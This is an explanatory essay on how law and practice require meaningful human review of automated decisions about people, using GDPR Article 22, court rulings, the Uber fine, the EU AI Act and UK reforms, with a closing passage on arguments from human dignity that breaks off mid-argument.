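# Human oversight of automated decisions about people, and whether some should be barred to protect human dignity

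## What an automated decision is, and what the human is there to do

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Examples are a bank's computer turning down an online loan application that no employee has read, and Norway's immigration directorate granting a residence permit by software alone. The software can be simple. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) includes systems that run on fixed rules as well as those that use artificial intelligence (AI).

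Full automation is less common than partial automation, at least in migration offices. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) draws on a survey of European migration and asylum systems by Derya Ozkul, who found some human involvement in most of them. Software that scores, sorts, summarises or recommends while a human formally decides is called decision support.

Lawmakers worried about either arrangement tend to require that a human review the output, approve it, or at least have the power to overturn it. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) cites a review by Ben Green of 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. (Crick is chief scientific adviser at a British government department but wrote in a personal capacity.) The human makes a difference only if they could reach a different result from the software's, which takes information, competence, time and authority. Review by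 someone who has all four is meaningful human involvement.

### One benefit claim, from data to appeal

Consider a woman who applies for housing support. She is fictional, and so are the figures, but the stages are ordinary.

A claimant fills in a form with her income, her rent and the names of the people she lives with. The agency's software adds what other offices hold on her, such as earnings from tax records, and a statistical model uses all of this to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the claim is to be false. If the score is below 70, a threshold the agency has set, the software pays the claim without anyone reading it. At 70 or above, the file goes to a caseworker, who can ask for payslips and interview her before accepting or refusing the claim. The agency sends her a letter with the outcome and, ideally, the reasons. If she thinks a refusal is wrong, she can appeal to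 a second official or a tribunal.

Whoever sets the threshold decides how many honest people will face an investigation, before any caseworker opens a file. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are false. At a threshold of 70, the software catches 16 of them and also flags 49 honest claims, so about three flags in four are wrong. If the agency lowers the threshold to 60, the software might catch 19 false claims and flag 98 honest ones, so more than four flags in five are wrong. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article on how regulators use human reviewers, note that a classifier that catches more true cases will usually raise more false alarms too.

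So people are already involved at the start, when they choose the data, the model and the threshold. The caseworker later acts on a single claim before the decision takes effect. A manager might monitor the refusal rate from week to week, with the power to switch the model off. The appeal officer acts last and only helps those who appeal.

That last limit is serious because a person can hardly contest the part a score played in her case if she has never heard of the score. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, warned that people in Britain get too little information about the use of AI in decisions and lack effective ways to challenge the results. Crick makes the related point that the official at the screen is only one of the humans in "human oversight", and that the person whose case it is needs notice,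 reasons and somewhere to take a complaint.

A caseworker who sees only the files that the software passes on can do nothing about the others. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare eligibility system that should alert an official when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. It adds that deployers (the bodies that use such systems) often assume this handover will happen automatically. Without a built-in mechanism for this, the software may process a case with conflicting records like any other.

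### In the loop and on the loop

The caseworker is a human in the loop, someone who must act on each case before the decision takes effect. The manager who sees the weekly refusal rate is a human on the loop, someone who monitors the system and can step in but does not act on every case. If nobody fills either role, humans are off the loop.

Humans in the loop and on the loop catch different faults. A manager on the loop may notice that refusals doubled after a software update, which a caseworker looking at one file could easily miss. But the manager won't learn that one claimant's high score came from a namesake's tax record. In-the-loop review is also far more expensive, because the work grows with every claim.

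Crootof and colleagues define the human in the loop more widely than others do, as an individual involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. Their definition includes people whom others would place on the loop. They deliberately do not require the person to be effective, because they wanted to study the law as it is, and on their account the law regularly puts people into automated processes without making sure they can do the job. Their example of the lift shows that whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is described. The human operator has gone if the task is moving the car up and down, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. An agency that wants to claim human control can often describe the task so that somebody has it.

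It seems best to distinguish a human's presence from meaningful involvement. The Joint Committee did so in its September 2026 report on AI. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee thought a human in the loop was not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the output. Crick would add that the person needs permission and the practical power to act on a disagreement in the time available. A reviewer's ability to override, or depart from, the system's output is of little use if managers discourage it or the queue leaves no time for it.

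### How a flag or a summary can settle a case

Much European law on automated decisions attaches its safeguards to those based "solely" on automated processing, so deployers have a reason to stress that a person took the final step. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "streaming" tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers scrutinized applicants with higher risk ratings more closely. According to Palmiotto, when two civil society groups challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them.

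That was formally correct. But suppose two applicants submit identical papers, and one is rated low and the other high. The officer with the low-rated application skims it and approves. The officer with the high-rated one has instructions to look closely, and a close look at almost any bank statement will turn up something to ask about. Refusals can then accumulate among the applicants who were scrutinized, which makes the rating seem accurate. Palmiotto reports that applicants of certain nationalities were refused more often and waited longer. It is hard to say how much of that came from the streaming, since the Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020 before a court could hear the case, and the full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

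A flag can also do harm before anyone decides the case. Since 2019 the Home Office has used another tool to look for sham marriages, which gives couples who register to marry a green or red rating. A red rating could bring interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days, and officials have questioned couples about their sex lives. The age gap between partners was one of the risk factors. An official chose to investigate each couple, and another may well have cleared them afterwards, but the couple had still gone through the investigation. Palmiotto calls this "automated suspicion" and wants to distinguish it from ordinary triage, meaning the sorting of a workload.

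The distinction seems right, and it can count for or against a system that sorts cases. Britain's scheme for settling EU residents after Brexit used software to send complex applications to more senior caseworkers. The European Commission regards that sort of case management as low risk because an official who receives the wrong file can pass it on. That reasoning is fair when the category given to a file determines only who reads it, but much weaker when the category also determines how carefully they read or what they read first.

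Some systems automate only favourable decisions. Under the rules of ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa, the software issues an authorisation if its checks against databases and risk indicators produce no hit, and a national official handles the rest. Norway splits its family immigration and citizenship cases in a similar way. This protects people from being refused without a human reading their case, but it also means that officials see only applications the software has already flagged as possible problems.

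Summaries influence decisions less visibly. Undark's *How AI May Reshape Humanitarian Decisions About Refugees*, an opinion piece by the researcher Mona Hedaya, describes British trials in which AI tools summarize asylum interview transcripts and retrieve policy information for caseworkers. The Home Office found that the tools saved time but that some summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. If a summary omits an applicant's explanation for giving two different dates, the caseworker sees only the contradiction. She can check the transcript, but summaries save time only if she usually doesn't. The trials were small and don't show how often a bad summary changes an outcome.

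In each of these examples, a human could have decided otherwise but may have had little reason to. "Quasi-automation" is the term in the literature for human decisions that amount to accepting a system's output. Automation bias, which means following the system even when other available information shows it to be wrong, can lead to quasi-automation. The EDPS recommends that deployers treat a system as if it were operating on its own when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations.

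### What the human is for

Policymakers who require a human in the loop seldom say what they want that person to do. Crootof and colleagues blame what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in the machine, recall a matching strength in people, and add a person without asking how the two will work together. To remedy this, Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles the person could have. Five of these matter most for decisions about people.

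The most familiar purpose of human review is correction. The reviewer may catch a factual error, adjust a sound general rule to an unusual case, or counter a bias in the system. To do this, the reviewer must be able to change the result and presumably needs evidence besides the score, since the score can't be used to check itself. The record of Michigan's unemployment agency gives a rough idea of what correction can achieve. Its system, MIDAS, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and, when no answer came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others in other ways, so the gap does not reliably measure the reviewers' contribution.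 The review was also a poor check, since nearly half of the fraud findings that went through it were wrong.

A human whose role is to give reasons for a decision must understand how the system reached it to justify it honestly but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, does not need the power to change it. Without that understanding, the explanation is made up afterwards. The claimant may still find it persuasive, which is a reason to be wary of judging this role by how satisfied people feel.

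A human may also be there so that somebody is legally or morally answerable. This is fair if the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision, as a doctor who is free to ignore a diagnostic program plausibly does. In practice, a clerk with no real authority can take the blame just as well, which may shield the people who designed, bought or deployed the system.

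Of the roles a human can play, slowing decisions down requires the least of the person, who could be quite bad at judging cases and still do it. Crootof and colleagues call this friction. Software can send out thousands of accusations overnight. Requiring a person to approve each one delays them, which gives others time to notice that something has gone wrong.

Protecting dignity is the hardest of the human's roles to define, partly because people disagree about what dignity includes beyond each person's inherent worth. On a strong view, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, so even a poor reviewer supplies something a machine cannot. On a weaker view, dignity depends on whether the human listens, considers the person's particular circumstances and gives them a chance to contest the decision. A reviewer who never reads the file clearly fails to protect dignity on the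 weaker view, and probably on the strong view too if she only clicks a button.

The other four roles are to step in when the system breaks down, help people use it, preserve the reviewer's own job, and serve as proof that someone has done something about the risks. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently there for that last purpose.

One person can fill several of these roles, and can succeed in one while failing in another. A caseworker might spend an hour listening to our housing claimant and accurately explaining her score, but have no authority to change it. She has given reasons and perhaps treated the claimant with respect, but she has corrected nothing. Her colleague might fix wrong scores without ever meeting or writing to a claimant. The roles can also conflict. A judge might predict reoffending less accurately than a program does, and a society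 might still want the judge because of what it owes the defendant. That choice may be defensible, but nobody can defend or attack it while the official reason for having the judge is that judges catch errors.

### A pension, a fraud flag and an asylum claim

The roles carry different weight in different decisions, and three cases cover much of the range.

In the first case, a pension office raises every pension once a year in line with a price index. If prices have gone up by 3 per cent, a pension of 1,000 euros becomes 1,030. This is an automated decision about each pensioner's income, and it needs no AI. It is hard to see what a reviewer would add by reading each adjustment, since there is nothing to weigh. The useful people here are the legislators who chose the formula, an auditor who checks the program, and someone pensioners can phone when the office has the wrong amount on record.

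Software that flags possible benefit fraud estimates a probability from patterns in other people's claims, but the agency ends up accusing one person of having done something. A reviewer can usually check the facts, for example by looking at payslips or asking a landlord to confirm the rent. A competent reviewer with enough time could therefore correct many errors, but a hurried one could approve an unchecked accusation that costs a family its income.

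Another example is the refusal of an asylum claim. A man says the police in his country tortured him. He has few documents, so the decision depends heavily on whether an official believes his account, and the official may have learned of it through a machine's summary. Outside evidence that the decision was wrong may never turn up. If it was wrong, the state may send him back to the people he fled, and a later appeal might not undo that.

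Few people would want an official to deliberate over a pension, or software alone to refuse an asylum claim. The reasons are harder to state, and they depend on three questions. The first is whether human review works, for example whether a reviewer catches false fraud flags. The second is who is responsible for the result when an official relies on software that is wrong. The third is whether there are decisions no machine should make, even if it would make them well.

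## What the law requires of human review

Laws differ on when a person must review a case and what that person must be able to change. In Europe the main rules come from data protection law, which has restricted automated decisions about people since the 1970s. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for those who make or use certain systems. Britain inherited the EU's data protection rule and has recently loosened it.

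### From a French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The European rule goes back to France's data protection law of January 1978, which parliament passed after a public row over a plan to link government files on citizens. Article 2 barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's conduct, even partly, on an automated profile of their personality. A ministry or a company could use such a profile if the decision also had another basis. The law also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results that an institution used against them.

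Later European law mostly followed the weaker rule, which covered ministries and companies. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The right applied only if the decision had legal effects or significantly affected the person, and if the processing evaluated something about them, such as their creditworthiness or performance at work.

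In a memorandum on its 1992 draft of the directive, the European Commission worried that because the output of sophisticated software looks objective, a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This fairly describes automation bias in people who do take part in the decision. The Commission seems to have wanted the rule to cover an official who strictly applies the computer's result. But the word "solely" most naturally describes decisions in which no official is involved, and lawyers have argued ever since about how broadly to read it.

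### The prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, replaced Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

If software refuses the housing claimant from the previous section and nobody reads her file, all three elements are present. The refusal is a decision, no human took part in it, and it determines whether the state will help with her rent. Software that picks which advert she sees normally falls outside the rule because the choice has so little effect on her. Article 22 does not mention AI, and its wording does not require the software to evaluate anyone. The yearly pension increase therefore plausibly falls under Article 22,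 though it would not have fallen under the 1995 directive.

Article 22 is phrased as a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which left it unclear whether someone must object before the rule applies. If so, a company could automate its refusals until a customer complained. The EU's data protection regulators treated the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took the same view in 2023.

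There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person. The regulators' example is an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically sift them by hand.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. A public agency will usually need this one.
- The person has explicitly consented. This is of little use to a welfare office, since a claimant who needs her rent paid can hardly refuse.

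A company that relies on contract or consent must still offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. If a statute authorises the automation, legislators must write safeguards into it, but Article 22 does not list which ones. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

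Under the exceptions, nobody has to read the claimant's file before the refusal goes out, and someone reads it afterwards only if she asks. She may not know that she can. A survey by the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five Dutch residents had not heard of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

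### When a human does not count

The regulators' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, finalised in 2018, say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, and the reviewer should consider all the relevant data.

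This is close to what meaningful human involvement means in general, except that the regulators did not mention time. Perhaps they thought it was implied, since a reviewer needs time to consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in April 2023, in a case brought by several drivers whose accounts the taxi platform Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees on a specialist risk team had made the decisions. The court did not accept that their involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what those employees knew or were qualified to judge. Uber therefore had to show that its employees had meaningfully reviewed the cases, and a general description of the team was not enough. That seems right, because a driver who has lost his account cannot find out how the company reviewed his case.

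In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority went a little further in a draft it opened for comment. PPC Land reports that reviewers would need genuine authority to overrule the software and would have to use that authority when a case warrants it. The second condition is harder to check because someone first has to establish which cases warranted an override.

### A score that other people act on

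Often one organisation calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score estimating how likely a person is to repay. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor SCHUFA rating, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the rating. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

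That argument had some support in German law. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice had found that a decision was not automated if a score merely gave a human the basis for making the final decision.

The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, holding in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a loan refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to the applicant, and the bank could not do so because it did not know the method.

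Because the test is a practical one, a credit agency's duties now depend partly on how its customers use its scores, which it may not know much about. Suppose two lenders buy the same score from SCHUFA. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below a certain figure. The other also reads their payslips and bank statements, and refuses 55 of every 100. The score looks like an automated decision when the first lender buys it and perhaps not when the second does, though SCHUFA did the same thing both times.

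It is less clear how the ruling applies within a single organisation. A welfare agency that scores claims for its own caseworkers holds both the score and the file, so the gap that worried the Court is narrower. But it would be strange if a caseworker who always followed the score counted as involved in the decision merely because her own agency had produced it. The Court's concern about circumvention seems to apply to her too.

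The British visa streaming tool would be a harder case, since nobody has shown that a high rating almost always led to refusal. One could argue that the officer "drew strongly" on the rating when deciding how closely to examine an application, but that stretches the Court's words. A flag that influences an investigation but doesn't determine its result may fall outside Article 22.

Regulators and courts have continued to apply Article 22 to credit checks. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under the article in September 2025. It also reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

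### An explanation that someone can use

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, to help them contest those decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in case C-203/22.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which then resisted telling her how the assessment worked. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

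For the housing claimant, a useful explanation might read: "Your score was 74. The tax records show a second job that you did not declare. Without that job your score would have been 52, and we would have paid your claim." If the second job belongs to someone with the same name, she now knows what to dispute. She would have learned much less from the model's equation, even though it contains more information. Such an explanation can still mislead, because the company chooses which changes to mention and may leave out the one that matters most.

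The Court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests in that case. A national law can't rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In November 2025, according to PPC Land, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations. In April 2026, the Dutch authority published a draft on explanations that covers how specific they must be and what trade secrets can justify withholding.

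### The Uber fine of August 2026

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions concerned a system that, according to the regulator, had no human reviewer. The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement from CNIL, the French data protection regulator. The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands.

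Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily blocked accounts when it detected possible fraud, and low ratings could lead to a temporary or permanent block. Blocked drivers could not earn money on the platform. CNIL reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

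The decision still allows platforms to rate drivers and dismiss bad ones. But Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at these cases first. A review on request, after the driver had already lost a week's income, would not have met that demand.

Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. *Uber fined €825M* (2026), from the Dutch technology outlet IO+, reports the company's position that most suspensions were short, a human was always involved in permanent deactivations, and drivers could appeal. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021, and said it had abandoned the practices years ago.

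The disagreement about permanent deactivations could matter well beyond Uber. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, a law firm's summary, describes the finding as a lack of *meaningful* human involvement, which is easier for the authority to prove than a complete absence. If Uber can show that an employee opened some of the files, the authority will have to argue that opening them was not meaningful involvement. The judges would then have to decide what an employee must do with a file for her involvement to be meaningful.

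Uber has appealed, and the fine may be overturned. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that nearly 40 per cent of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would replace the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which an organisation may make them. Contract, legal authorisation and consent would still be among those conditions.

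The proposal's main change is to the contract exception. At present, a company must show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract, and a critic can object that an employee could have made it. Under the proposal, that objection would no longer count against the company. A bank could use software to refuse small loans even if its loan officers had time to review the applications themselves.

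There is a reasonable case for the proposed text. On a strict reading of "necessary", the exception covers almost nothing, because a human could make nearly any decision if the company hired enough people. Customers may also prefer an answer in a minute to one in a week. But the strict reading makes companies pay for human review before the decision, and without it more people would have to rely on asking for a review afterwards. PPC Land says the analysis of Uber's conduct would have looked different under the proposed text.

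The proposal had not become law by late August 2026, when PPC Land described the text of Article 22 as still subject to change. Companies therefore remain bound by the 2016 wording. The Commission proposed its changes to the AI Act separately, and those have progressed faster.

### What the AI Act asks of reviewers

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when no human meaningfully took part in a decision, whereas the AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems even when a human makes the final decision. It also sets out what must be in place for that human. High-risk systems include many of those used to make decisions about jobs, school places, public benefits, credit, policing and asylum.

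Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
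- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Some of these requirements are easier to meet than others. An engineer can build an override button and an inspector can test it, but "remaining aware" of automation bias is a state of mind. A provider could claim to have met that requirement by putting a warning on the screen, yet a reviewer may know that people trust software too much and still trust it too much late in the workday.

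Article 26 places the remaining duties on the deployer. A welfare agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Like the GDPR guidelines, Article 26 does not mention time for review, although "support" could arguably include a manageable caseload.

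The two articles depend on each other. Even a well-trained caseworker can't interpret a score properly if the provider's screen shows nothing else, and an excellent screen won't help much in an office where managers discipline people for overriding the system.

Article 14 sets stricter requirements for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, one of the two may be the person operating the system. The second check could catch false matches that the first person missed, but it will catch fewer if both people trust the system or if the second can see what the first concluded.

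There is an exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, if EU or national law treats the two-person rule as disproportionate. The argument for it is practical, since a police patrol at night or a small border post may not have a second trained person available. But a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, which is presumably when a second opinion is most valuable. The exemption removes only the requirement for two people, and the rest of Article 14 still applies. In addition, Article 26 forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based "solely" on the output of a system that searches recorded footage for faces. That brings back the word that has caused so much trouble in data protection law. (The Act also bans a few practices outright under Article 5.)

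None of these duties on reviewers is in force yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as those for benefits, jobs and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2027, a housing claimant in the EU has to rely on data protection law and any protection in her country's welfare law.

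### Britain's new rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A improves on the EU text in one respect. The statute itself defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, whereas EU regulators had to make that point in a guideline. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A clerk who merely approves a score should not count as meaningfully involved.

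However, a finding that a decision is solely automated now has fewer legal consequences. While the bill was in Parliament, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* pointed out that the bill would end the rule allowing automated decisions in only three circumstances. Article 22B still tightly restricts decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A company may automate most other decisions if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result.

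A landlord could therefore use software to reject a tenant in London because of her income and rental history without needing an exception, as long as she can ask for a human review afterwards. If the software also used her medical records, the landlord would need her explicit consent or a narrow legal ground.

Article 22D lets a minister make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. The minister could require trained reviewers with enough time, or declare that a quick look is sufficient. Parliament has to approve the regulations but cannot normally amend them.

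The British approach is arguably more honest, because companies that can lawfully automate have less reason to pretend that somebody is reviewing each file. They still have some reason, since the Article 22C safeguards don't apply to decisions with a meaningful reviewer. But people have lost the general rule that a human should be involved before a serious decision affects them. Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that the government's outlook and the Act had "decimated" protection against automated decisions, Computer Weekly reported.

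According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, however, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, told the committee that the problems AI poses for privacy and data protection are complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

The committee of MPs and peers disagreed in its report of 14 September 2026. It found that a human's mere presence is not enough and asked the government to strengthen the safeguards around automated decisions in British data protection law, as Legal Cheek reported. It also wanted clearer law so that the safeguards work in practice, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

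In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights also complains that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. The committee's point is wider than human review, but it applies there too. A council that buys a fraud model may not know why it flags certain claims, in which case its caseworkers lack the information they need to review those claims meaningfully. More training for caseworkers would not solve that problem by itself. The committee wanted duties of due diligence along the whole supply chain, from design to use.

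The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026 and came late. In a letter reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners and academics complained that the deadline had passed without a reply. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government's eventual reply made no commitment to an AI bill or a statutory oversight body. The government will keep the existing laws under review. The round-up mentions no change to the rules on human involvement, so Articles 22A to 22D appear to be unchanged.

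### How a nominal reviewer can remove protection

EU and British data protection law both give people special protection against decisions made without human involvement, so an organisation can avoid the duties that come with that protection by adding a human. This is how the law should work if the human has a real part in the decision, but it is a weakness if the role is nominal, because the person affected may end up worse off than if the organisation had openly automated the decision.

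Suppose a welfare agency in the EU wants its software to refuse housing claims. If it openly automates the decision, it needs a statute that authorises the practice and contains safeguards, and it must explain the logic to claimants who ask. It could instead have a clerk approve 300 refusals a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the clerk has 96 seconds for each, and she has learned that her manager dislikes overrides. The agency then puts an official's name on the letters and maintains that a human makes every decision. If nobody challenges this, claimants receive the same refusals but lose the Article 22 safeguards and probably the explanation too. They keep their ordinary rights to see and correct their data, and any appeal under welfare law.

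The agency would be breaking the law as the regulators and the Amsterdam judges understand it, because the clerk's involvement is not meaningful. SCHUFA gives the claimant a further argument, at least if the score came from an outside company. But somebody has to prove what happened in the office, and the claimant sees only the letter. A regulator can demand the agency's records, but usually investigates only after a complaint.

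The records may not show whether the review was more than nominal either. In the earlier example, the software flagged 65 claims and 49 of them were honest. A careful caseworker who checked payslips would clear most of the 49, so if the agency's caseworkers clear only two of the 65, their review is probably nominal. But if a better model got 62 of its 65 flags right, a caseworker who cleared only the other three would be doing her job perfectly. A low rate of overrides is therefore ambiguous until someone independently checks a sample of the cases, which a claimant cannot do and few laws require.

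The AI Act avoids part of this problem because its duties do not depend on the word "solely". Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even when a human formally made the decision, however nominal their role.

But the Act has a related weakness. Under Article 6, a system on the list of high-risk uses can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, so the agency's fraud score should remain high-risk. It is less clear whether a tool that summarises asylum interviews would. Its developer could call it preparatory because a caseworker reads the summary and decides for herself, and would then not have to give her any of the oversight features in Article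 14.

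## Arguments that a machine's decision can violate human dignity

According to the 2026 paper *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States are among those that have endorsed a right to human review of important AI decisions. If machine error were the only reason for this right, the right would lapse once machines made fewer mistakes than people. Those who want it to last usually appeal to human dignity.

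### From Kant to the object formula

The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that things have a price and can be replaced by something of equal value, while people have dignity and have no equivalent. He concluded in 1785 that one must treat humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. This rule allows a passenger to use a bus driver as a means of getting to work, because the driver has agreed to it and has ends of his own, such as earning wages. Forcing him to drive would treat him merely as a means.

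Germany's constitution of 1949 opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the jurist Günter Dürig turned Kant's thought into a legal test, now known as the object formula, under which the state violates dignity when it degrades a person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The Federal Constitutional Court adopted the test, and in 2006 it struck down a provision that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), a sceptical law review article, cites the ruling for its condemnation of state action in which people are "treated as objects and at the same time deprived of their rights".

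In that case, a minister would have given the order and a pilot would have fired, with no machine involved. Human decisions can therefore treat people as objects too, and showing that a machine's decision does so requires a further argument.

Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights follows the German model: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." Most rights can give way to other interests, as privacy does when a tax office checks someone's income, but the German court does not weigh dignity against anything. Someone who could show that automated refusals violate dignity would therefore not have to show that the refusals do more harm than good, which makes the claim powerful but easy to abuse.

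The object formula cannot by itself determine whether a decision violates dignity. In a wiretapping case in 1970, the German court conceded that people are often mere objects of the law, since they must obey it whatever their interests, and that the formula only indicates where to look for violations. A pensioner whose pension rises with the price index is, in a sense, a number in a calculation, but hardly anyone thinks this degrades her. A further criterion is needed to distinguish her from a person whom the state does treat as an object.

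### What a perfect machine would leave to complain about

If software turns down the housing claimant from the earlier example, she might object that it counted a namesake's second job as hers. That would make the decision inaccurate, and the agency would need better data. She might object that the letter gave no reasons, in which case the agency owes her an explanation. Or she might accept that the refusal is correct, fully understand why, and still object that no human being considered her case.

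If a machine always reached the right result and always explained it accurately in plain words, the complaints about accuracy and explanation would no longer apply. The only one left would be that no human made the judgment.

Arguments from dignity are often persuasive because of cases of error. Huq begins with one told by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who applied for federal housing assistance and did not get it because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it. The story is a good reason to want competent people involved in such systems, but the fault lay in the background check, and an accurate check would have served Taylor as well as the official did.

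A machine can decide perfectly only where there is a right result. A pension increase has a right result, and a fraud allegation usually does. An asylum claim may also depend on a fact, such as whether the police tortured the applicant, even if nobody can now establish it. But it also depends on how much danger the applicant must face before the state has to protect him. That is partly a question of values, which someone else would have to answer for the machine.

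### Judgment as an individual

People who object to profiling often complain that a score treats them as one of a type. The computer scientist Reuben Binns has written about the value at stake under the name individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits without generalising from other cases. As an argument against machine decisions, it runs as follows:

1. The state owes each person a judgment of her own conduct and circumstances.
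2. A statistical model judges her by what happened with other people whose data resemble hers.
3. So a decision that rests on the model wrongs her, even if it is correct.

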